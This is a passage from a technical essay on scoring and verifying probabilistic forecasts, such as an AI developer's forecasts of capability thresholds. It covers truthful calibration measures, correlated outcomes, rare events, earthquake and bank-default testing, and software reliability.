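U-calibration also gives forecasters a reason to lie because it rewards them for exaggerating their uncertainty, and noise doesn't fix that. Suppose 100 events have a 20% chance and another 100 have an 80% chance. Someone who takes precautions only when the forecast is above 21% will skip them for the events honestly forecast at 20%. If more than 21 of those 20% events happen, which has about a one-in-three chance, that person would have done better to follow a constant forecast of 50% and take precautions every time. U-calibration counts the difference as a loss.

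A forecaster who says 40% and 60% instead leads the same person to take precautions every time, as the constant forecast does, and so records no loss. The 40% forecasts would mislead someone with a cutoff of 41% only if more than 41 of those 100 events happened, which has a less than one in a million chance. The exaggerated forecasts therefore score much better, although the true probabilities would usually have served people with cutoffs between 20% and 40% better.

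Qiao and Zhao's alternative, step calibration, compares the sum of the forecasts at or below a cutoff with the number of those events that happened. The error is the largest gap, in either direction, across all cutoffs. The dishonest 40% forecasts produce a gap of about 20, because they imply 40 events and only about 20 happen. Combined with subsampling, step calibration limits the gain from lying to a constant factor when outcomes are independent, and it still limits the losses of people who rely on the forecasts.

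### Why no sequential measure is exactly truthful

These remedies leave some incentive to lie. Gokul and colleagues proved that any complete and sound measure must do so when outcomes arrive one at a time, even if the outcomes are independent. Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved related results in 2026.

The argument relies on an unlikely history, such as ten fair coin flips that all land tails, followed by ten events that are certain to happen. The coins all land tails once in 1,024 times. When they do, the honest forecaster has given heads a 50% chance ten times without heads ever coming up, and has then made ten correct forecasts of 100%. If it had said 50% all twenty times, it would look perfectly calibrated, because ten of the twenty forecast events happened.

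On a long enough record of this kind, a complete and sound measure should give the second version a lower error. So a forecaster who plans to be honest except after such a run of tails has a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

This version assumes that the measure ignores the order of the forecasts. To drop that assumption, Gokul and colleagues start with a typical miscalibrated record and replace its entries one at a time until it is calibrated. The expected error must fall at some step. At that step, there is a history after which saying 50% about an event that is sure to happen gives a lower expected error than saying 100%.

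They also show why exact truthfulness makes a measure behave more like the Brier score. If every event has a 75% chance, a forecaster who always says 50% has at most three times the honest forecaster's expected error under any exactly truthful measure, however long the record. So if the honest forecaster's expected error goes to zero as the record grows, the expected error of the forecaster who always says 50% must too.

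The unavoidable gain from lying can be tiny. For 40 forecasts of fair coin flips, the guaranteed gain is less than one ten-trillionth of the difference between the measure's expected values for calibrated and miscalibrated records. If each event instead has a 10% chance, the same formula gives about 0.4% of the corresponding difference, because a long run without events is then much more likely.

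### Ignoring small errors

Gokul and colleagues also show how to make the incentive to misreport exponentially small. The verifier takes an existing calibration measure, subtracts an allowance for bad luck, and counts anything below the allowance as zero. Honest forecasters then nearly always score zero, so they have almost nothing to gain by lying. Adding a small multiple of the Brier score also keeps the gain small as a proportion of the total score.

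The method works with smooth calibration error, but the bounds for a related measure, kernel calibration error, are easier to apply to short records. This measure multiplies the two errors in each pair of forecasts, gives the product less weight the further apart the forecasts are, and takes the square root of the average of these weighted products.

Over 40 forecasts, an honest forecaster's expected kernel error is at most about 8 percentage points, so misreporting can't lower it by more than that. With an allowance of 16 points, misreporting can lower the expected score by at most 1 point. But a developer whose forecasts are all 15 points too high will then often score zero too, apart from any Brier term.

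A longer record allows a better compromise. Over 1,000 forecasts, an allowance of about 3 points limits the gain to 0.2 points. Raising the allowance to 30 points would cut the gain to less than a thousandth of a point, but the measure would then detect only the worst miscalibration.

### Forecasts made all at once

The impossibility result doesn't apply if the forecaster states all its probabilities before seeing any outcomes, as the developer does with each quarterly list. The developer can still pool its forecasts, as in Seidenfeld's argument, though it can't make up for earlier errors within the same list.

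Each bin adds about the same amount of chance error to the calibration error K, whether the bin is large or small, so a forecaster who pools forecasts into fewer bins gets a lower error. In Hartline and colleagues' simplest solution, the verifier sorts the forecasts by size and divides them into a fixed number of equal groups, breaking ties at random. With two groups of five, the developer who honestly says 50% and 10% still has an expected error of 0.034. Saying 30% for everything now gives 0.038 instead of 0.017, so the developer does better by being honest.

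They also designed a measure that needs no choice of groups. It splits the forecasts at a cutoff, squares the total error on each side, adds the two squares and divides by T², then averages the result over all cutoffs between 0 and 1. If the outcomes are independent, this measure is exactly truthful, complete and sound. However, in this example, saying 30% for all ten thresholds has the same expected score as honesty, 0.017. If the verifier instead draws the thresholds at random from a large pool in which half have a 50% chance and half have a 10% chance, honesty has the lower expected score, 0.017 compared with 0.021 for always saying 30%.

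*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to questions with more than two possible answers. Its truthful measures also rank predictors more consistently than ordinary calibration error, whose rankings can change with the number of bins.

Both of Hartline and colleagues' measures assume that the events are independent. Without independence, the error due to chance can depend on how the forecaster groups the events. Suppose, as before, that a single breakthrough with a 30% chance decides whether the model crosses all ten thresholds or none. Under the averaged-cutoff measure, honestly saying 30% for each threshold gives an expected error of 0.21. Saying 5% for five of them and 55% for the other five reduces it to about 0.17.

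### Choosing a measure

For a verifier with ten forecasts a quarter, the main options are:

| Measure | Incentive to misreport | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | None | Does not separate miscalibration from unavoidable uncertainty |
| Equal groups, with each quarter scored separately | None if outcomes within a list are independent | An honest forecaster's average error never approaches zero |
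| Subsampled smooth calibration error | Limited to a constant factor | Lying can still pay, and the theorem does not say how much |
| Kernel error with a 16-point allowance, over a year | At most 1 point | Misses many errors smaller than the allowance |

Scoring each quarter separately stops the developer from using one list to make up for errors in the previous one, because earlier results don't enter the new score. But every list is short, so chance adds 0.034 to each quarter's score in the running example, and averaging over many years doesn't reduce this amount. The verifier can estimate it from the stated probabilities but shouldn't subtract the estimate from the score, because the developer could then improve its result by moving its forecasts towards 50%, where the deduction is largest.

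The Brier score is the safest basis for any reward or penalty, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, even when outcomes are correlated. The verifier can still separate out its calibration component afterwards. But a developer that expects journalists or regulators to judge it by a published calibration chart has a reason to improve the chart even if that worsens its Brier score.

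## What do correlated outcomes do to a track record?

Forecasts that depend on a shared cause tend to turn out right or wrong together, so a verifier learns less from them than from the same number of unrelated forecasts. For example, one breakthrough in training could push a model past ten capability thresholds at once. The developer's record would gain ten entries, but they would mostly reflect one chance event.

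### Effective sample size

Correlation measures how closely two outcomes move together, from 0 for unrelated outcomes to 1 for outcomes that always match. If n independent outcomes each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

A smaller number of independent outcomes would give the same variance. That number is the effective sample size:

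n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If outcomes have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, 40 forecasts carry about as much information as 4.5 independent ones (40/8.8). If each event has a 5% chance, luck typically moves the observed frequency by about 10 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points if the events were independent. Adding more forecasts with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is five here. Spreading the forecasts over time helps more. Four quarterly lists of 10 forecasts, with a correlation of 0.2 within each list and none between lists, carry about as much information as 14 independent forecasts.

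The formula gives the precision of the average, but not the chance of a particular record, such as one with no crossings. Suppose 40 thresholds each have a 5% chance of being crossed. In one case, there is a 21% chance of a breakthrough, which would give each threshold an independent 24% chance of being crossed, and no threshold can be crossed without it. In another case, 18 of the thresholds share a single cause, so they are crossed together or not at all, and the other 22 are independent. The average correlation is about 0.2 in both cases, but the chance of no crossings is 79% in the first and 31% in the second.

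### What a clean record shows

Suppose a developer states 1% for each of 40 thresholds when the true probability is 5%. If the crossings are independent, the model has a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of crossing none of them, so the verifier will probably see at least one crossing. If one common cause decides all 40, that chance rises to 95%, and the understatement almost always goes unnoticed.

The table also shows intermediate cases, where the thresholds fall into groups and a separate cause decides each group. The last column compares how likely a clean record is under the two probabilities.

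| Separate causes | No crossings if each has a 5% chance | No crossings if each has a 1% chance | Evidence for 1% over 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 1.04 to 1 |
| 4 | 81% | 96% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 40 | 13% | 67% | 5.2 to 1 |

Correlation can also make an honest developer look badly calibrated. If the developer correctly states a 5% chance of crossing each of 40 thresholds, and the outcomes all depend on a single cause, the model has a one in twenty chance of crossing all 40. A verifier who assumed independence would calculate that chance as about one in 10⁵² and conclude that the forecasts were worthless.

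### One at a time or all at once

Correlated outcomes are much less of a problem if the forecaster learns each result before making the next forecast. Dawid's calibration theorem doesn't assume that outcomes are independent, because it concerns a forecaster who updates every day. Dawid contrasts this with issuing a year of daily rain forecasts on 31 December and never updating them.

The daily forecaster can use earlier results. In the example with one common cause, a developer that receives results one by one says 5% for the first threshold. It then says 100% for the other 39 if the model crosses the first, and 0% if not. The forecasts show that only the first outcome was uncertain.

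This also lets the verifier calculate how much luck to allow for. If the forecaster states the right probabilities in sequence, its errors are uncorrelated, however closely the outcomes are linked. The variance of the gap between the number of events and the sum of the forecasts is then the expected total of p(1 − p) over all the forecasts. In the sequential example, that total is 0.0475, all from the first forecast. If the developer instead states 5% for all 40 thresholds at once, the same calculation gives 1.9, but the true variance is 76.

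In another of Dawid's examples, a forecaster states a temperature each evening that the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Warm days come in spells, but the forecaster adjusts the stated temperature to account for them. If the forecaster's beliefs are right, whether each maximum falls above or below the stated temperature is like an independent coin toss, so a long record with 80% above would be strong evidence against the forecaster. If the forecaster had instead issued the whole year's temperatures in advance, on 31 December, an unusually warm year could produce the same record even if the forecaster had made no mistake.

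Psychologists who study calibration often ask people a batch of questions without giving feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein pointed out that earlier studies had not tested whether people regarded the questions as independent, but guessed that the widespread overconfidence found in those studies was real.

Late results cause the same problem as simultaneous forecasts. If the developer issues ten forecasts every quarter and each has a one-year deadline, it will have issued 40 before the first ten are all resolved. A single cause could affect all 40, and the developer would have had little chance to learn from it.

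Long deadlines can also distort the count, because a question can resolve "yes" early but can resolve "no" only at the deadline. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test question that asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The test set included only questions resolved by January 2024, so the answer had to be yes. A verifier should wait until every forecast in a list has reached its deadline before comparing the list with the results.

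### US presidential elections

Every four years, election forecasters publish probabilities for each state, but these don't provide 50 independent tests because a polling error in one state often appears in others. If the correlation between states were 0.2, a set of 51 forecasts (including Washington, DC) would provide less evidence than five independent ones. Using county results wouldn't help much, since neighbouring counties are likely to be even more closely correlated.

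Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it would take to tell good forecasters from bad ones. They began with national winners, assuming that elections are independent and that each forecaster's skill never changes. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight had been over four elections, needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 2,236 years.

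They then simulated state results, using FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as if it were the truth. This preserved the correlations between states and made that model a perfect forecaster by construction. The table shows how long it took to reliably distinguish the perfect forecaster's record from those of four others.

| Compared with | Brier score on state results | Average error in electoral votes |
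|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 56 years | 156 years |
| The Cycle | 68 years | 2,612 years |
| The Economist | 84 years | More than 4,000 years |
| PredictIt | 88 years | 176 years |

State results therefore help a good deal, but 84 years of elections contain more than 1,000 of them. A forecaster who does better on states may still do worse on the national winner, because a few large, close states matter most to that result. The simulation also assumes that nothing about elections changes over the centuries, so real comparisons would probably take longer. It doesn't test which of the real forecasters is best, because it assumes one of them is.

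In the actual record, a ranking can flip from one election to the next. Grimmer and colleagues compared forecasts based on polls with forecasts based on "fundamentals" such as economic growth. The poll-based forecasts of the national vote were more accurate in 2008 and 2012, and the fundamentals-based forecasts were more accurate in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, the average error was 0.9 percentage points for the poll-based forecasts and 1.0 for the fundamentals-based ones.

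### Bank loans

Banks have far more data than election forecasters, but a recession causes many borrowers to default at once. Many banks sort their borrowers into grades and estimate the probability that a borrower in each grade will default within a year. Regulators use these estimates to decide how much capital a bank must hold, so a bank can benefit from making them too low.

The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) examines this problem with a simple model. A borrower defaults if the value of its assets falls too low, and that value depends partly on a factor common to all borrowers and partly on the borrower's own luck. The "asset correlation" measures how much the common factor matters. The resulting correlation between defaults is much smaller, but it still has a large effect.

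The table shows how many defaults it would take for a regulator to reject an estimate of 1%, if it wanted to reject correct estimates at most 1% of the time. The last column uses the effective sample size formula.

| Asset correlation | Default correlation | Rejection point, 1,000 borrowers | Rejection point, 10,000 borrowers | Effective size of 1,000 borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 19 | 125 | 1,000 |
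| 5% | 0.41% | 35 | 322 | 196 |
| 10% | 0.94% | 49 | 470 | 96 |
| 20% | 2.41% | 77 | 755 | 40 |

At an asset correlation of 20%, the regulator has to tolerate a default rate of more than 7% before rejecting an estimate of 1%. Having ten times as many borrowers barely changes that threshold.

The studies also simulated five years of defaults among 1,000 borrowers whose true default probabilities were half a percentage point higher than the bank's estimates. With independent defaults, two tests each missed the understatement about 37% of the time. With moderate correlation between borrowers and between years, one missed it 76% of the time and the other 86%. The Basel Committee volume concludes that "no really powerful tests of adequate calibration" were available and that there seemed to be no way to develop them. It recommends also examining how banks produce their estimates and comparing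 those estimates with ones from other sources.

Ignoring the correlation leads to false alarms. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, simulated a test that assumes defaults are independent and is meant to reject only 5% of correct estimates. With an asset correlation of 5% and a true default probability of 5%, it rejected 22% of correct estimates with 500 borrowers and 37% with 10,000. False alarms became more frequent with more borrowers because the deviation the test allowed shrank, while the effect of the common factor stayed the same size.

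They then applied the test to loans that 45 EU banks had made to small and medium-sized businesses. It flagged grades containing 16.7% of the money at risk. After they allowed for correlation between borrowers and from one year to the next, the share fell to about 3%. They took these correlations from earlier research because eight years of data were too few to estimate them. When they assumed weaker correlations, the share was 11.1%.

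A verifier of AI forecasts would have even less data for estimating correlations, and the developer would have an incentive to blame any bad result on a shared cause. The verifier should therefore decide, before the results arrive, how much correlation to allow for.

### Exploiting correlation

A developer can make its record look longer by adding nearly identical questions. It could split "breaking into a defended network" into 40 thresholds for slightly different networks and state 1% for each. If the same skill decides them all, the developer will very likely have a clean record, as in the earlier example, even if the true probability for each is 5%.

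The same trick can distort a comparison with a rival forecast. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of crossing all ten related thresholds and otherwise crosses none. The verifier forecasts 30% for each threshold, and an uninformed developer forecasts 60%. If the model crosses all ten, the likelihood ratio favours the developer by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, although the verifier's forecasts were exactly right. The ratio is misleading because multiplying the ten probabilities counts one success as ten independent ones.

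Forecasters can also gamble on a single event that affects many questions. Paleka and colleagues describe someone who has to answer many questions in September 2024 about US politics and economics in 2025. An honest forecaster estimates each answer under both possible results of the presidential election and averages the two estimates. A forecaster who mainly wants to top the ranking can pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate were certain to win.

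Suppose each party has a 50% chance of winning, and each question has an 80% chance of a "yes" under one party and 20% under the other. The honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. If the gambler answers 80% each time, its expected score is 0.16 when the party it bet on wins and 0.52 when that party loses. The gambler therefore does worse on average but beats the honest forecaster about half the time.

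An honest forecaster can lose even when nobody gambles deliberately. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one coin toss sets the same probability for every event, either 25% or 75%. Before the toss, the right forecast for each event is 50%. But if one rival always says 25% and another always says 75%, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster over enough events.

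Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. If a different cause drives the outcomes in each of three periods, the gambler in the earlier example would have to guess right all three times to be likely to win, which has a one-in-eight chance. The forecasts also have to start at different times. If a forecaster answers questions about 2025 and 2026 on the same day in September 2024, the same election can affect both sets of outcomes.

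### Counting clusters

A verifier can remove most of the reward for padding by grouping related questions into clusters and counting each cluster once. For example, it could average the scores on the 40 network thresholds and give that average the same weight as a single unrelated threshold. The verifier should choose the clusters before seeing the results, since otherwise it could group the developer's successes together and count the failures separately.

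It is hard to tell which questions have correlated outcomes. A new training method could improve a model at both hacking and biology, so questions about thresholds in the two fields may be correlated even if they look unrelated. Paleka and colleagues note that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic can affect almost every question about the real world. The cautious choice is to treat each quarterly list of questions as one cluster, which leaves four observations a year. A developer that was equally likely to forecast too many or too few threshold crossings each quarter would forecast too few in all four quarters one time in 16 by luck.

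Clusters can be correlated with each other too. Casellina and colleagues examined one test that treats each year as a single observation and uses the second-highest default rate in eight years. It wrongly rejected about 5% of correct estimates when years were independent, but about 11% when the common factor had a correlation of 0.4 from one year to the next. Successive AI models could have a similar problem, since developers often reuse data and training methods.

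Frongillo and colleagues proved that a suitable contest can still pick out a good forecaster if each event is strongly linked to only a limited number of others. The number of events required for their guarantee grows with the square of the size of these clusters. For two forecasters, a 95% chance of success and a tolerance of 0.1 in mean squared error, the guarantee requires about 230,000 independent events, or 23 million if each event belongs to a cluster of ten. These are worst-case figures, and a typical contest may need far fewer events, but the result does not show that a record of 40 is enough.

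### Scoring joint forecasts

The verifier can also ask the developer how likely the model is to cross each possible number of thresholds, from none to all. A coherent forecaster, in Dawid's sense, can give these probabilities. Ten thresholds require 11 of them, while a full joint forecast, with a probability for every combination of outcomes, would require 1,024.

Proper scoring rules work for any set of outcomes when exactly one of them will happen, so the verifier can apply the logarithmic score to the number of crossings. Suppose two developers both state 30% for each of ten thresholds. One thinks the crossings are independent. The other expects a single breakthrough to decide most of them, and gives 65% to no crossings, 25% to ten, and 10% split evenly among one through nine. If the verifier scores the thresholds separately, the two developers get the same score whatever happens. The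 table shows their penalties when the verifier scores the number of crossings instead.

| Crossings | Developer expecting a shared cause | Developer expecting independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 12.0 |

This kind of scoring also treats the honest developer in the earlier example more fairly. If the developer gives a 5% chance of crossing each of 40 thresholds and the model crosses them all, separate logarithmic penalties add up to about 120. If it also gave a 5% chance of crossing all 40 together, its joint penalty is only about 3. A developer that forecast independence can't blame a shared cause afterwards without contradicting its forecast.

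A developer should also allow for mistakes in its own methods. Dawid cites an argument by J. M. Harrison that people who suspect they may be miscalibrated should never treat two events as independent, since the same person is judging both. Suppose a developer thinks that 40 unrelated thresholds either all have a 1% chance of being crossed or all have a 9% chance, and considers the two cases equally likely. It should state 5% for each threshold and 35% for no crossings at all. If it were sure that each threshold had a 5% chance, it should state 13% for no crossings.

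A joint forecast for a quarter still provides only one test, because only one number of crossings will occur. The verifier can get a more detailed forecast by revealing the results one at a time and asking the developer to update its probabilities for the remaining results before each one. The product of the probabilities it gave to the actual results is the probability it assigned to the whole sequence, so its logarithmic penalties add up to the penalty for a full joint forecast. This works only if the developer doesn't know the results in advance, so someone else has to run the tests or keep the results sealed.

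## How much can outcomes reveal about rare events?

It takes hundreds or thousands of comparable trials to learn much from outcomes about an event with a probability of 1% or less, even when no common cause links those outcomes.

If an event has probability p, the chance that it never happens in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A verifier can rule out a given p at the 95% level once this chance falls to 5%, which takes about 3/p trials without an occurrence.

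| Probability to rule out | Trials needed with no occurrence | Time at 40 trials a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 months |
| 1% | 299 | 7.5 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 75 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 749 years |

Ruling out a probability of 1% takes 299 trials if the event never happens and 473 if it happens once. Forty forecasts without the event rule out only probabilities above about 7%.

Choosing between two stated probabilities is somewhat easier. Suppose a developer says 0.1% for each of a long series of thresholds, a rival says 1%, and the rival is right. The developer's expected Brier penalty is higher by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081 per forecast. Each threshold the model crosses adds about 0.018 more to the developer's penalty than to the rival's, but each one it doesn't cross adds about 0.0001 less. The developer therefore has the better score unless the model crosses more than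 one threshold per 182 forecasts. After 200 forecasts, the developer still has a 40% chance of leading, and the rival needs more than 1,000 forecasts for a 95% chance of being ahead.

Suppose the developer says 0.1% and a rival correctly says 1%. In a likelihood comparison, each crossing multiplies the odds in the rival's favour by ten, and each non-crossing reduces them by about 0.9%. The natural logarithm of the odds grows by 0.0141 per forecast on average. At that pace, the odds reach 20 to 1 after about 213 forecasts, or more than five years of quarterly lists. But crossings are rare, so a real record moves in jumps. There is a 12% chance of no crossings in 213 forecasts, and the odds would then favour the developer's wrong number by about 7 to 1. An exaggerated probability takes longer to expose. If the developer says 1% and the truth is 0.1%, the same calculation gives 445 forecasts.

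### Always saying zero

If an event has probability p, a forecaster who always says zero has an expected Brier penalty of p, while one who states the true probability has an expected penalty of p(1 − p). For a 1% event, the two penalties are 0.0100 and 0.0099. A forecaster who knows only that the event is rare can therefore score almost as well as one who knows its exact probability.

A forecast's expected Brier score depends on its absolute distance from the true probability. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) points out that a forecast of zero therefore scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true probability is 1%, a cautious developer who says 3% has a worse expected score than one who calls the danger impossible.

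The logarithmic score depends on ratios of probabilities. It imposes an infinite penalty if an event happens after a forecast of zero, so nobody who thinks the event possible can expect to gain by saying zero. Serafini and colleagues compare a forecast four times too high with one a thousand times too low. The low forecast does better under the Brier score, while the high one does better under the logarithmic score. They suggest that the logarithmic score may suit alarm systems better, because overconfidence there can lead to deaths.

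A developer can avoid the logarithmic score's infinite penalty for wrongly forecasting 0% by saying 0.01%. Until the event happens, that developer will score better than an honest rival who says 1%. If the true probability is 1%, there is a 37% chance that the event won't happen in 100 independent forecasts.

Even a very large sample can fail to show which of two forecasters is more accurate. Earthquake forecasters divide a region into small cells and state the chance of a quake in each. Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 cells, each with a true probability of 0.1%, so about ten would have a quake. One forecaster stated 0.1% and another stated a third of that. A forecaster won only if a confidence interval for the difference in their scores excluded zero. The correct forecaster won 21% of the time with the Brier score and 30% with the logarithmic score. Nearly all the remaining comparisons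 were inconclusive.

### A betting score for earthquakes

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project that tests forecasts against later earthquakes, has ranked some models with a "parimutuel gambling score". In each cell, the forecasters bet on "quake" and "no quake" in proportion to their probabilities, and those who backed the actual outcome share the pool. If p̄ is the average forecast, forecaster i wins pᵢ/p̄ − 1 when there is a quake and (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p̄) − 1 when there isn't. With a true probability of p, the expected winnings are

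(pᵢ − p̄)(p − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

If the average forecast is too high, the second bracket is negative, so forecasters below the average expect to win more the lower their forecasts are. For example, suppose the true probability is 0.1% and three forecasters say 0%, 0.1% and 0.5%, which average 0.2%. The forecaster who says 0% expects to win about 0.0010 per cell, twice as much as the one who is exactly right.

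With only two forecasters, the one closer to the truth wins on average. But some researchers scored each model in a separate game against a common reference model and compared the winnings, which reintroduces the bias. In the 10,000-cell example, when the reference forecast was five times too high, this method favored the forecast that was three times too low 33% of the time and almost never favored the correct one.

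The bias arises because each forecaster's forecast changes the odds at which everyone bets. Barreras and Riascos's contract, which compares two forecasters' Brier penalties, avoids this problem.

### Judging forecasts after a disaster

In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Estimates made in the days before put the chance of a strong earthquake in the area at roughly 0.1%. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

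*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case to illustrate the problem with examining forecasts only after a catastrophe. A forecaster then does best by always predicting catastrophe, because nobody checks the false alarms.

One simulation generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part. An "extremist" also knew it but always added 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. A third forecaster always gave the long-run average.

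| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster was by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. This advantage disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster can then predict the extremes.

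Giving disasters extra weight creates a milder version of the same incentive. If a verifier multiplies the Brier penalty by 10 when a disaster happens and leaves it unchanged otherwise, a developer who believes the chance is 1% minimizes its expected penalty by reporting about 9%. If the multiplier is 100, the developer does so by reporting about 50%.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that sorting a record by outcome can mislead. If a developer forecasts a 1% chance of an event on 1,000 occasions and the event happens on ten of them, the developer's calibration is perfect. But a verifier who looks only at those ten will find that the developer called every one of them very unlikely. Sorting by forecast avoids this problem, because the verifier then compares the ten events with all 1,000 occasions on which the developer said 1%.

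A verifier who cares most about disasters can instead give more weight to questions about severe damage. The developer might state the probability that damage from an incident will exceed each of several amounts. The verifier then averages the Brier scores for the largest amounts, whatever the damage turns out to be. Under a score of this kind, Lerch and colleagues' perfect forecaster came first again, with a penalty of 0.018. The forecaster who always gave the long-run average was close behind at 0.019, and the extremist got 0.575.

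Such scores reward honest forecasts, but they don't extract more evidence from the outcomes. When Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores identified the better of two forecasts, the ordinary logarithmic score generally did at least as well as the weighted ones. They attribute this to a theorem of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, a likelihood-ratio test detects it at least as often as any other test with the same false-alarm rate, and the logarithmic score is closely related to the likelihood ratio.

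### What scores miss in the tail

Some questions about disasters concern outcomes more extreme than any on record, such as the greatest damage an AI system could cause. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that whichever proper scoring rule the verifier uses, two forecasts can differ enormously about such extremes and still have almost the same expected score.

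In the proof, G is the true distribution of damage and F is a distribution with a much heavier tail, so extreme damage is far more likely under F. A forecaster reports a mixture that gives a small weight λ to F and the remaining weight to G. As λ shrinks, the mixture's expected score approaches that of G under every proper scoring rule. But for any λ above zero, F accounts for most of the mixture's probability of sufficiently extreme damage, so the mixture keeps F's heavy tail.

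One developer might correctly say that no incident can cause more than $1 billion of damage, while another gives nearly the same forecast but adds a one-in-a-million chance of damage between $1 billion and $1 trillion. Their worst cases differ by a factor of 1,000. But their expected penalties under the logarithmic score differ by only about a millionth per incident, and it would take about three million incidents for the likelihood ratio to reach 20 to 1 in favor of the first.

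The theorem covers the worst possible outcome and how quickly a tail thins out. A verifier can still score the probability that damage will exceed $1 billion, because that is an ordinary yes-or-no question. Brehmer and Strokorb note that high quantiles, such as the amount that only one incident in 1,000 exceeds, are also easier to score. A verifier should therefore ask about specific levels of harm. But the sample size problem remains, as *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes in discussing the limits of scoring rules for machine learning.

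### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced the same problem when computers took over control of aircraft. A typical requirement was that a flight system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check this by running the system and waiting for a failure. The average wait would be about 1.1 million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

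They also considered extrapolating from debugging. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as programmers removed its bugs. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the failure rate suggested that the program would meet the aircraft standard once they had removed 23 bugs. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, so it takes longer to find, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

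Butler and Finelli found one exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year wait falls to 1.3 years. They thought few safety-critical systems would qualify, since flight controls handle about ten inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior view of the failure rate should conclude from a period t₀ without failures. The chance of surviving a further period t is

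t₀/(t₀ + t).

If a system runs for 1,000 hours in testing without failure, an observer without strong prior beliefs should give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. To be confident that it will run for a million hours, the observer must have been nearly that confident before the test began.

A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started with no view should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again. Dawid's base-rate learner uses the same formula for rain. For a company that has released ten models without a serious accident, the probability is 11/12, so the chance that the next release causes one is about 8%. The calculation assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones,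 which is doubtful when each model is much more capable than the last.

Looking back at their original paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reported that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the tests then matter more, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the checking program recognises every failure. They also denied that their original paper had set a fixed numerical limit for all software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

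### Probabilities of AI catastrophe

Human extinction caused by AI would be a unique event, so forecasts of it cannot be checked against a record of similar cases. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should give no weight to the probabilities people have given for such an extinction.

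They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to point to past cases, as car insurers do, but no past case is similar enough to AI causing human extinction. The second is to rely on a well-tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency changes with size, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment, which differs widely between people. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more.

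Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions can't show whether the forecaster exaggerates tiny probabilities. They imagine a set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Two forecasters know and report each true probability, except that one never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that detecting the difference would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

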